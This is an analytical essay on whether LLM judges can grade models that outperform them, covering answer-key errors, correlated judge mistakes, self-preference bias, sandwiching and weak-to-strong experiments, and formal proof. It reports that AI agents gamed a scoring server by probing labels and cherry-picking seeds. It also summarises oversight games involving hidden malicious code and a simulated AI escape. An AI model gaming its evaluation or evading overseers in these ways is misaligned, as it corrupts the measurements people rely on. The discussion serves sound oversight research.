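Most open-ended work has no proof to settle a dispute, and researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes this as a test of convergent validity, measurement theory's term for agreement between a new measure and an already validated one. The test is only as good as the older measure, which here is human rating. According to a review that the paper cites, twenty years of human evaluation in language research produced no shared practice, and many studies defined their criteria vaguely or not at all.

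Researchers often validate judges on SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries, but they don't always give the judge the same instructions as the human raters. The human raters assessed five summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, meaning the quality of individual sentences. Of three later studies that had models rate fluency, one reused this definition but confused poor fluency with a speech disorder, one wrote its own definition, and one gave none. They also used different scales, including one from 1 to 3 and one from 1 to 100. If a model's scores correlate with the human scores under these conditions, it is unclear what the two have in common. Vague instructions may even inflate the correlation, because very uncertain human ratings can make an automatic judge look better than it is.

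Better instructions would fix much of this, but they would not help with answers that the raters cannot assess. Krumdick and colleagues found that their judges did much worse on questions the judges could not answer themselves, which is a reason to doubt that a judge stays as reliable when the work gets harder.

### Errors in the answer keys

For questions with definite answers, researchers can check both human raters and model judges against an answer key. They have nothing further to check the key against, and answer keys contain errors.

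On *MT-Bench*, GPT-4 graded answers to math and reasoning questions against references it had written itself. Prompted by earlier work at Inflection AI, Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the references for all 40 questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The questions were well within the reviewers' ability, so they could write correct solutions themselves.

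Expert authors make mistakes too. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. According to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch estimated at the original release that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review. The revised set appeared on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the revision addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Among the 50 hardest problems, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

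A review that relied partly on models found errors that the expert authors and vetters had missed. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the company Prime Intellect, described the same pattern in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*. He said evaluation builders turned first to undergraduates for their questions, then to PhD students, then to leading experts, and have since repeatedly found that a model's answer was right and the expert's was wrong.

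Using models to correct a key need not be circular, since a mathematician can often confirm an error that a model points out. But if models flag problems because their own answers differ from the key, they will not flag mistakes they share with it. Correcting only the flagged errors would then raise the models' scores more than correcting every error would. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the revision, while the rankings stayed similar. The same would happen if the old key had simply marked correct answers wrong, so the rise in scores cannot show whether the review missed shared mistakes.

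A strong judge can mark a correct answer wrong by following a faulty key. In 11 of the 100 disagreements that Ballon and colleagues examined, the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and the same pairs reversed, but (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general answer that included this pair. GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the reference as correct, marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge, generally the worse judge, marked it right.

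Anyone can show this error with a line of arithmetic, but arithmetic can't show that a model ranked two essays wrongly, so nobody knows what a similar audit of an essay judge would find.

### Why agreement among judges can mislead

A common defence is to use several judges and trust the verdicts on which they agree. How much this helps depends on how often the second judge repeats the first judge's mistakes. Suppose judges A and B both pass a piece of work. By Bayes' rule, B's pass multiplies the odds that the work is good by the probability that B passes good work that A has passed, divided by the probability that B passes bad work that A has passed. If B is right 90% of the time whatever A does, this ratio is 0.9/0.1, so the odds become nine times better. If B makes exactly the same mistakes as A, it passes everything that A passes, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

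Even a modest overlap in errors makes agreement between judges much less reliable. With three independent judges that are each right 90% of the time, only about one unanimous verdict in 730 is wrong. Suppose instead that 5% of the work has a kind of flaw, or a kind of merit, that all three miss, and that their remaining mistakes are independent. Each judge is still right 90% of the time, but about one unanimous verdict in 17 is wrong. Adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot bring the error rate of a majority vote below 5%.

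Researchers cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether judges are accurate or share the same mistakes. If two judges give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 95% of outputs, each could be right about 97% of the time and make mistakes independently, or each could be right only 90% of the time and share most of their mistakes. To find out which is true, researchers need to know the correct verdicts for some outputs, and if they had those for the work in question, they would have less need for a panel of judges.

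In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far real models share errors. Their measure works like Cohen's kappa, but it uses the probability each model gives to each option, and its baseline is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean they tend to make the same mistakes.

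Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend also holds for judging, researchers who pick the strongest models for a panel will be picking those most likely to share blind spots. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and models available by early 2025, so it is only suggestive for today's judges of open-ended work.

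### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors affect grades as well as panels. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions without reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%). Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy, and was generally weaker for larger judges.

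This can happen even if the judge has no preference for familiar work. A judge without an answer key will pass wrong answers that it would have given itself, as in the arithmetic of nested errors. The effect on leaderboards is the same either way. Many leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking to prevent it from favouring itself, but closely related models still benefit.

The same study also found, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, that students gained more from a weak supervisor when the two had made different mistakes beforehand. A student can learn from its supervisor where the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. A weak-to-strong experiment that takes its supervisor, student and judge from a single family may therefore have both small real gains and unreliable grades.

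Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied the narrower question of whether judges favour their own answers. A judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may really be better. To separate these possibilities, they had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of ten. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The bias score is

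$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

where ρ<sub>own</sub> is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders, and ρ<sub>other</sub> is how often it picks a designated answer when both are by other models. In a separate test, the judges had to recognize the better of two answers whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Picked its own answer | Picked the designated answer | Bias score | Recognized the much better answer |
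|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.31 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.15 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.02 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.23 | 84% |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three were close to neutral. All three groups included judges that could recognize much better answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) presented the study as evidence that smarter models are not fairer judges and may be more biased. The first claim is right, but the article does not mention that nearly half of the models were harsher on their own answers than on others'.

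The study is also circular, to a lesser degree, in the way it investigates, because it relies on two strong models to define equal quality. If a judge correctly noticed a merit in its own answer that both models had missed, it would look biased. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. The two models' scores also differed by more than a quarter of a point on about half of the answers, so the threshold for equality is small compared with their disagreements. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, the automated method and three human experts agreed on 79.8% of pairs about whether the answers were equally good. The experts could make this check because the requests were ordinary, such as how to clean a showerhead.

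The bias score can also reflect general preferences about style, which Yang and colleagues intend the subtraction to remove. When both answers come from other models, either can be the designated one, so a preference for one style helps the designated answer about as often as it hurts it. A judge that favors long answers and writes long answers would get a positive bias score even if it favored a rival's long answers just as much.

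### The experimenter's regress

Scientists have faced a similar circularity with physical instruments. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins described a dispute over gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists had to know which detectors worked. But a working detector registers waves when they are present and nothing when they are absent, and the physicists disagreed about whether they were present.

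Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments and logic alone could not end it, and that physicists settled the dispute partly through social judgments, such as whose work they considered competent. He contrasted the dispute with building a new kind of laser, where the regress never started because a working laser could burn concrete.

A student that outperforms its judge creates the same difficulty. Researchers can't tell whether the judge is good enough without knowing whether its low marks for the student are correct, and they need a good enough judge to know that.

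Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, disputed Collins's account in the 1990s. He argued that Weber's critics had won on the evidence. They had fed artificial pulses of known energy into the detectors, and their own equipment had picked these up better than Weber's. Weber replied that real waves might produce signals of a different shape. Researchers can test a judge similarly, by planting known mistakes in good work and counting how many it finds. A judge that misses them has failed, but one that finds them may still miss the mistakes in work far better than the researchers could have written. Weber's objection has some force here, because nobody knows what such mistakes would look like.

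### How thermometers improved without a perfect standard

The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a more hopeful case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on a glass tube and divided the space between them into equal degrees. But when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44. It seems one would already need a correct thermometer to find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature.

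People got past this in stages. They first judged temperature by touch, and trusted the first instruments because the readings mostly agreed with what they felt. They then used the instruments to correct their sense of touch. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, and people accepted that the water was the same and the difference came from their hands. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault found a test that didn't require knowing the true temperature. He put thermometers of the same type in the same bath, and rejected the type if their readings differed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave increasingly different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers with different amounts of air in them stayed close together. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. People justify each new standard by its agreement with the previous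 one, then use it to correct some of the earlier results while keeping most of them.

Collins and Chang both think scientists can begin without a perfect standard. They differ over what resolves a disagreement between instruments, and Chang's answer depends on conditions that a succession of model judges only partly meets.

The succession does have an independent starting point, since people can assess ordinary answers without a model's help. Researchers can also apply Regnault's test to a judge. They can reverse the order of two answers, reword the instructions, or retrain the judge from a different random start, and reject it if its verdicts change. As with thermometers, passing is not enough, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

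An older standard is harder to correct when people can't verify the new judgments. If two judges disagree about something people can check, as Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini did, the new judge can earn trust by correcting its predecessor. But if it reverses its predecessor's verdict on which of two research plans is more promising, people may be unable to tell whether the change is an improvement or a new mistake.

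Thermometer makers had a comparable problem at temperatures that melted their instruments. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much small pieces of clay shrank, and his scale put the melting point of cast iron at almost 18,000°F, compared with the modern figure of a little over 2,100°F. Other investigators tried the expansion of platinum, the amount of ice that a hot piece of metal could melt, and the time it took to cool. These methods relied on different physical effects, so they were unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Their rough agreement on temperatures much lower than Wedgwood's was therefore good evidence against his scale. Model judges are far less varied, because most are language models trained on overlapping text. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found continues, their mistakes will become more alike as they improve.

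Developers train models on judges' verdicts and may then use those models to build the next judges, whereas a furnace's temperature doesn't depend on which thermometer people trust. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that models and their evaluators may adapt to each other in this way while performance on independent criteria stalls or declines. Successive judges would then increasingly agree with the students they grade, which would look like progress to anyone who saw only the scores.

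## Experiments that keep the student below the judge

Weak-to-strong experiments can avoid grading superhuman work by using a student so much weaker than the gold judge that the judge's verdicts on it are trustworthy. Researchers find out which training methods help this student and treat the result as a model of the case in which the student outperforms everyone. As with drug tests on mice, they can measure the effects precisely but then have to argue about whether the results would hold in the case being modeled.

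The main reply to the judge ceiling argument is to run experiments on students less able than their judge. This reply accepts that judges have limits, but does not assume that the students of interest are near the judge's level. It needs a further argument that what works for a small student will also work for a superhuman one, and improving the judge would not provide that argument.

### Sandwiching

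Ajeya Cotra proposed a systematic version of this approach in 2021 and called it sandwiching. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had anticipated the idea in 2019. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues set out the procedure and reported a first small test.

Sandwiching places a model between experts who do the task better than it does and non-experts who do it worse. The non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result only once the non-experts are satisfied. Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from Cotra, in which people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. The model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician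 has, but also from much outdated and debunked material. Clinicians then check how well the group has done.

The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model, except that experts can supply the correct verdicts. Bowman and colleagues hope that repeated experiments will produce a technique that works on the first attempt, without expert feedback, so that people could eventually use it on models that outperform the experts too.

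In their own, simpler test, an answer key replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group of five people answered 100 questions from MMLU. Another group answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

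Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for doing too well alone. On MMLU, the excluded person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the others, and so beat the model, which was supposed to be more able than the participants. Keeping the model below the experts can be just as difficult, because a method that brings out more of what the model knows also brings its work closer to the experts' level.

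### An open-ended experiment

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses the same three levels, but with language models in place of the people. The supervisors have three billion parameters, and the students are Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The tasks are open-ended requests, so the student learns from answers the supervisor writes.

A student that simply imitates these answers also learns their flaws. To reduce this problem, the method, called ConG, uses two versions of the supervisor, one from before it was trained on preferences and one from after. As the supervisor writes, each possible next word *y* receives the score

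$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)}+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y)$$

where π is the probability that each version gives to the word. The first term favours words that preference training made more likely. With α = 1 it disappears and the supervisor writes as usual. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. The method considers only words that the later version finds at least a tenth as likely as its favourite, which keeps out words that are rare under both versions. The student first learns to write answers like these, and then learns to prefer them to its own.

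GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, compared each student's answers with those of a reference model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and the more difficult Arena-Hard. The researchers repeated the grading with GPT-5 and, for a tenth of the sample, with human raters. The table gives the average of four win rates, two of them adjusted for answer length or style.

| Student | Training | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5 | Human raters |
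|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 35.2 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitating the supervisor | 35.9 | 31.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ConG | 52.7 | 47.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 26.5 | 21.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Imitating the supervisor | 27.2 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | ConG | 41.6 | 36.6 | 44.1 |

GPT-5 was the strictest judge, but the improvement was almost the same under all three judges, at about 17 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama. ConG's lead over a version trained without the second stage was also similar, at 4.7 points for Qwen under GPT-4 Turbo and 4.6 under GPT-5. This is some evidence against a ceiling, because if GPT-4 Turbo had been unable to tell the best students apart, the differences between them should have been larger under GPT-5.

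The average scores also put all eight versions of each student in the same order under every judge, including the human raters. But the human raters judged only a tenth of AlpacaEval 2, about 80 requests, so their win rates have a standard error of more than five points, and some of the methods were less than a point apart. The human ratings support the large gain from ConG but cannot confirm the exact order.

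Agreement among the judges also doesn't rule out a preference they all share. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen's win rate under GPT-4 Turbo rose by 21.7 points, from 30.2% to 51.9%, but by only 10.7 points after the benchmark's adjustment for length. GPT-5 and the human raters showed nearly the same pattern, so about half of the improvement all three found on this benchmark was connected with answer length.

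Some of the improvement is easy to verify. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the untrained Qwen model named hexamethylenediamine, an ingredient of nylon. After training with ConG, it correctly named para-phenylenediamine. Any judge with a chemistry reference can confirm a correction like this. When every judge is more able than the student, their agreement shows that the student has improved in ways they can all recognize, but not how they would grade improvements that none of them could recognize.

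It is also unclear how far these students were below their first judge. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers for AlpacaEval 2, yet it rated the trained Qwen student's answers better than its own slightly more than half the time, before the adjustment for length. On MMLU, though, the student scores 71%, while GPT-4 scored 84% in the tests by Dorner and colleagues. The gap depends on the task, and parameter counts are a poor guide to it. GPT-5's verdicts are more reassuring because GPT-5 is much more capable than either student.

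Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with human supervision. The supervisors had learned their preferences from the scores of an eight-billion-parameter reward model, so the guidance did not come only from a weak source. The experiment also had no student trained on ideal answers, so the results show a gain but not how large it was relative to the possible gain.

### A task with a measurable outcome

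Researchers can avoid using a gold judge by choosing a task with fixed labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the Anthropic experiment that compared AI agents with human researchers. Its three tasks were to decide which of two chatbot replies was better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. On the chatbot task, the AI agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 and the human researchers reached 0.23.

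The agents did not have the correct labels, so they sent their predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. The server did not need to be more able than the student to score accurately, but the agents found ways to exploit it. They could submit as often as they liked, so they changed the answer to one question at a time and learned the correct label from whether the PGR rose. They also trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. On the programming task, they wrote tests and ran the code, and on the mathematics task they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. Neither of these last two shortcuts required the supervisor's labels or any knowledge the student already had.

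Wen and colleagues had the agents develop their methods on the chatbot task, then tested whether the methods transferred to mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for programming.

Wen and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system to test a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chatbot task. The method estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example and combines that estimate with the stronger model's answer. It raised the score by half a point, within the range of random variation. They suspect that they elicited the model's answer too crudely, by making it choose A or B without reasoning first.

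One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods stop working in larger models. But it shows that a method with a high PGR on a small student can fail on a larger one, even when the larger model is far from superhuman and researchers can still measure the result.

### What has to stay the same

Reliable grades may show that a method recovers most of the gap for a small student. To conclude that it would do the same for a superhuman student supervised by people, we must assume that several features of the experiment carry over.

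For these experiments to carry over to superhuman models, the small models would have to make the same kinds of mistakes as human supervisors. Burns and colleagues concede that the errors of today's small models may be different. A small model may mislabel a science question because it lacks a fact, while people might consistently prefer a persuasive argument that contains a subtle flaw. A student could learn to reproduce that consistent preference more easily than unrelated mistakes.

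A future student would also have to be no more inclined than today's students to copy its supervisor. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. Language models learn to predict human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would say, including their mistakes. Today's students have had no comparable training in predicting the answers of the small models that supervise them, so they may avoid copying mistakes more easily than a superhuman student would. That would make the experimental results too optimistic. Larger students copied fewer mistakes in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but that trend could reverse when the supervisors are people.

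A third assumption concerns how easily weak labels can elicit the student's knowledge. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments were pretrained on text by people who could already do most of the tasks, and some of the test questions probably resembled passages in that text. The paper calls this pretraining leakage. Nobody has written down examples of superhuman work, so a model might acquire superhuman skills another way, such as by trial and error, and those skills might be harder to elicit with weak labels. The paper's image-recognition experiment is some evidence against this worry, because the student outperformed AlexNet without having seen any labels in pretraining. But people recognize objects in photographs well, so the experiment does not test whether weak labels can elicit superhuman skills.

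Results also depend on how far apart the supervisor and student are. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports larger gains when the two were closer in size, and in the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. If people supervise a model that is much further above them than these students were above their supervisors, PGR may be lower, even if nothing else changes.

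Keeping the student below the judge also limits researchers to tasks that the judge can grade well, which tend to be tasks where good work is relatively easy to recognize. A method might succeed on these tasks because the student can also recognize good work and generalize from a few hints. This would not show that the same method brings out good ten-year research plans, which may be hard to assess even for the model that wrote them.

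With a superhuman student, researchers would also have to choose a method without grades to guide them. In today's experiments, they try several methods and keep the one with the best grades. Wen and colleagues say that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. Researchers can imitate the superhuman case now by fixing a method in advance and testing it once on a new task, which is close to what Bowman and colleagues recommend.

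Finally, the student would have to be as cooperative as today's small models. Bowman and colleagues want supervision methods to keep working when a model deliberately misleads people. Experiments with students that never try to mislead anyone cannot show whether a method would work on a student that does.

Better grading would not make these assumptions more likely to be true, because none of them is about the judge's accuracy. But researchers can test some of them with existing models. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. This would introduce human mistakes and test more realistically whether the student imitates its supervisor.

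### Shrinking the margin in steps

Researchers can also test what happens to a judge's grades as the student catches up with it. One design would work as follows:

1. Choose a task with correct verdicts that the judge never sees, such as programming problems with hidden tests.
2. Train a series of students with the same method and the same supervisor, starting well below the judge's level and ending well above it. Train a copy of each on correct labels to obtain the upper bound.
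3. Have the judge grade all the models without reference answers.
4. Calculate the PGR at each step, once from the judge's grades and once from the hidden verdicts.
5. Have weaker judges grade the same outputs.

The last step is useful because more capable students may also write longer answers or make different kinds of mistakes. If researchers change only the judge, the students' answers stay the same, so any change in the grades must come from the judge.

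The design needs students above the judge's level because results below it can look perfect until they fail. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the supervisor on 60%, the errors of all the models are nested, and the true PGR is 50% for every student.

| Student's true accuracy | Upper bound's true accuracy | True PGR | PGR from the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
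| 75% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 77.5% | 95% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the judge overrates all three models by the same 10 points, so the PGR is correct. In the last two, the upper-bound model is more able than the judge, and the judge grades it too low relative to the others, which makes the PGR too high. This happens even though the student is still at least 10 points below the judge. So in experiments that report a PGR, the judge needs a margin over both the upper-bound model and the student.

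If the errors were independent, the judge's PGR would be right in every row. Researchers who had only the first two rows could not tell whether the errors were independent, so they could not foresee the later results. A useful test would therefore have them predict the later results from the earlier ones before looking at the hidden verdicts. They could also check how quickly the judge's verdicts become less useful for estimating a student's accuracy, since the limit of 2/ε proved by Dorner and colleagues falls as the judge loses its lead over the student.

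*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varies the gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees, using four games. In one, two models debate a question and the overseer picks a side. In another, a model hides a malicious function in a program and the overseer has to find it. The other two are Mafia, a game of hidden identities, and a simulated escape by an AI system.

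They had different models play each role against one another, and used the results to give every model separate Elo ratings, as in chess, for overseeing and for evading oversight. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of general ability. They assumed that as general ability increases, skill in a game stays flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again. If that is right, we can't tell from a steady trend among today's models where that trend will end.

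The results varied with the game. In debates over TruthfulQA questions, more capable overseers judged better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the programming game, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because more capable attackers wrote working malicious code more often, not because they hid it better. Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points above the first trusted overseer in general ability, allowing for a chain of intermediate overseers. They put the success rate at 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. A margin in general ability is therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge will do on a particular task, and researchers would have to repeat the shrinking-margin test for each kind of work.

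The study measured how often overseers won. Unlike the proposed design, it did not train students on weak labels, so it cannot show how a judge's errors affect PGR. The escape game also had no ground truth, because another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the AI had escaped.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a closer test. It contains long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded the errors. The models tested varied widely in how well they found the flaws, so researchers could use the weaker ones as judges of the stronger ones.

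The notes on errors would also show whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. A judge that rejects a flawed proof because of a valid step is scored as correct, but may later reject a sound proof that contains a similar step. Such a judge would make more mistakes as the student improved and more of its work was sound, and researchers could not have foreseen this from the judge's earlier record of correct verdicts. Researchers would still have to train students on weak labels and have experts check their new solutions, because the existing notes cover only the solutions in the collection.

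## Standards that do not depend on the judge's ability

The fourth premise of the judge ceiling argument, that nothing else in the experiment supplies ground truth, is false for any task with an external standard, meaning a check whose result doesn't depend on the judge's ability. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can confirm that a game has ended in checkmate without understanding why either player moved as they did. With such a standard, researchers can grade a student that outperforms every judge. How far this weakens the argument depends on how much open-ended work these standards cover.

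### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A person or model states definitions and a theorem, then supplies a proof. The software checks that each step follows logically from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. This check does not depend on how anyone came up with the step, so it works the same way for a school exercise and for a proof that no mathematician could have found.

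On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

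The day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

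Those proofs need expert readers, so their grades depend on the readers' ability. OpenAI says its model has also made progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee first wants to be convinced the proof is correct. If the proof is beyond the committee's members, they may be unable to tell. A Lean version would remove that problem, though writing one takes extra work. Mint reports that an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, took 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalize and verify.

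### What a proof checker leaves out

Lean certifies that a formal statement is true, but not that it means what its author intended. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 10 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers. If a researcher accidentally gives a theorem impossible conditions like these, a student can prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics. Subtler mistakes can come from Lean's definitions. Subtraction on the natural numbers, for instance, stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

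A valid Lean proof may also differ from the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1,$$

which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a proof based on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, and asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). If researchers graded a student's written proofs this way, the student could get credit for corrections made by the translator.

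Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives, using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. This does not cast doubt on the main theorem, which the Lean code proves without the paper's version of the lemma. OpenAI told reporters that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the Lean code cannot confirm that the paper's argument is correct, and mathematicians will read and build on the paper rather than the code.

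They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether a program will eventually stop. The result covers all possible texts, so it does not prevent a mathematician from checking one carefully written statement. Researchers can avoid most of the difficulty in an experiment by fixing the formal statement in advance and having the student write the proof in Lean.

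Fixing the statements in advance also makes the scores easier to interpret. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had come up with some of the questions in the October release and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. A student that chooses its own theorems, or whose failures aren't counted, can produce many correct proofs without showing how good it is at proving what other people want to know.

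Researchers could use the same standard in a weak-to-strong experiment. OpenAI's release was not one, so it does not show what weak supervision can elicit. In such an experiment, a weak supervisor would choose between pairs of proof attempts, the student would learn from those choices, and Lean would check the student's solutions to open problems. Comparing these with the same model's solutions before training would show how much the supervision had helped. To calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), researchers could train a second copy of the model on Lean's verdicts and use its performance as the upper bound. If the student solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and that it couldn't solve before training, this would be evidence that weak supervision had elicited superhuman work, regardless of any gold judge's assessment.

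### Games

The rules of a game determine who wins, so a judge needs to understand only the final position, and results over many games measure a player's strength. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess results in *Transcendence* to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. They trained a language model to predict the next move in online chess games between players rated at most 1,000. Playing against the chess program Stockfish at reduced strength, the model reached a rating of about 1,500.

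The improvement depended on how the model chose its moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it expects a human to. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest move. If the model gives a move probability *p*, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability proportional to

$$p^{1/\tau}.$$

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among three mistakes. A model that copied them exactly would play the best move 40% of the time. Lowering its temperature to 0.5 would raise that to 57%, and lowering it to 0.1 would raise it to more than 99%. Lowering the temperature is like taking a vote among many weak players, in which mistakes that only a few make are outvoted.

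Voting does not help with mistakes that most players make. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500, but one trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second result to a lack of diversity in the data. Better players choose more similar moves, so there is less to gain from combining them.

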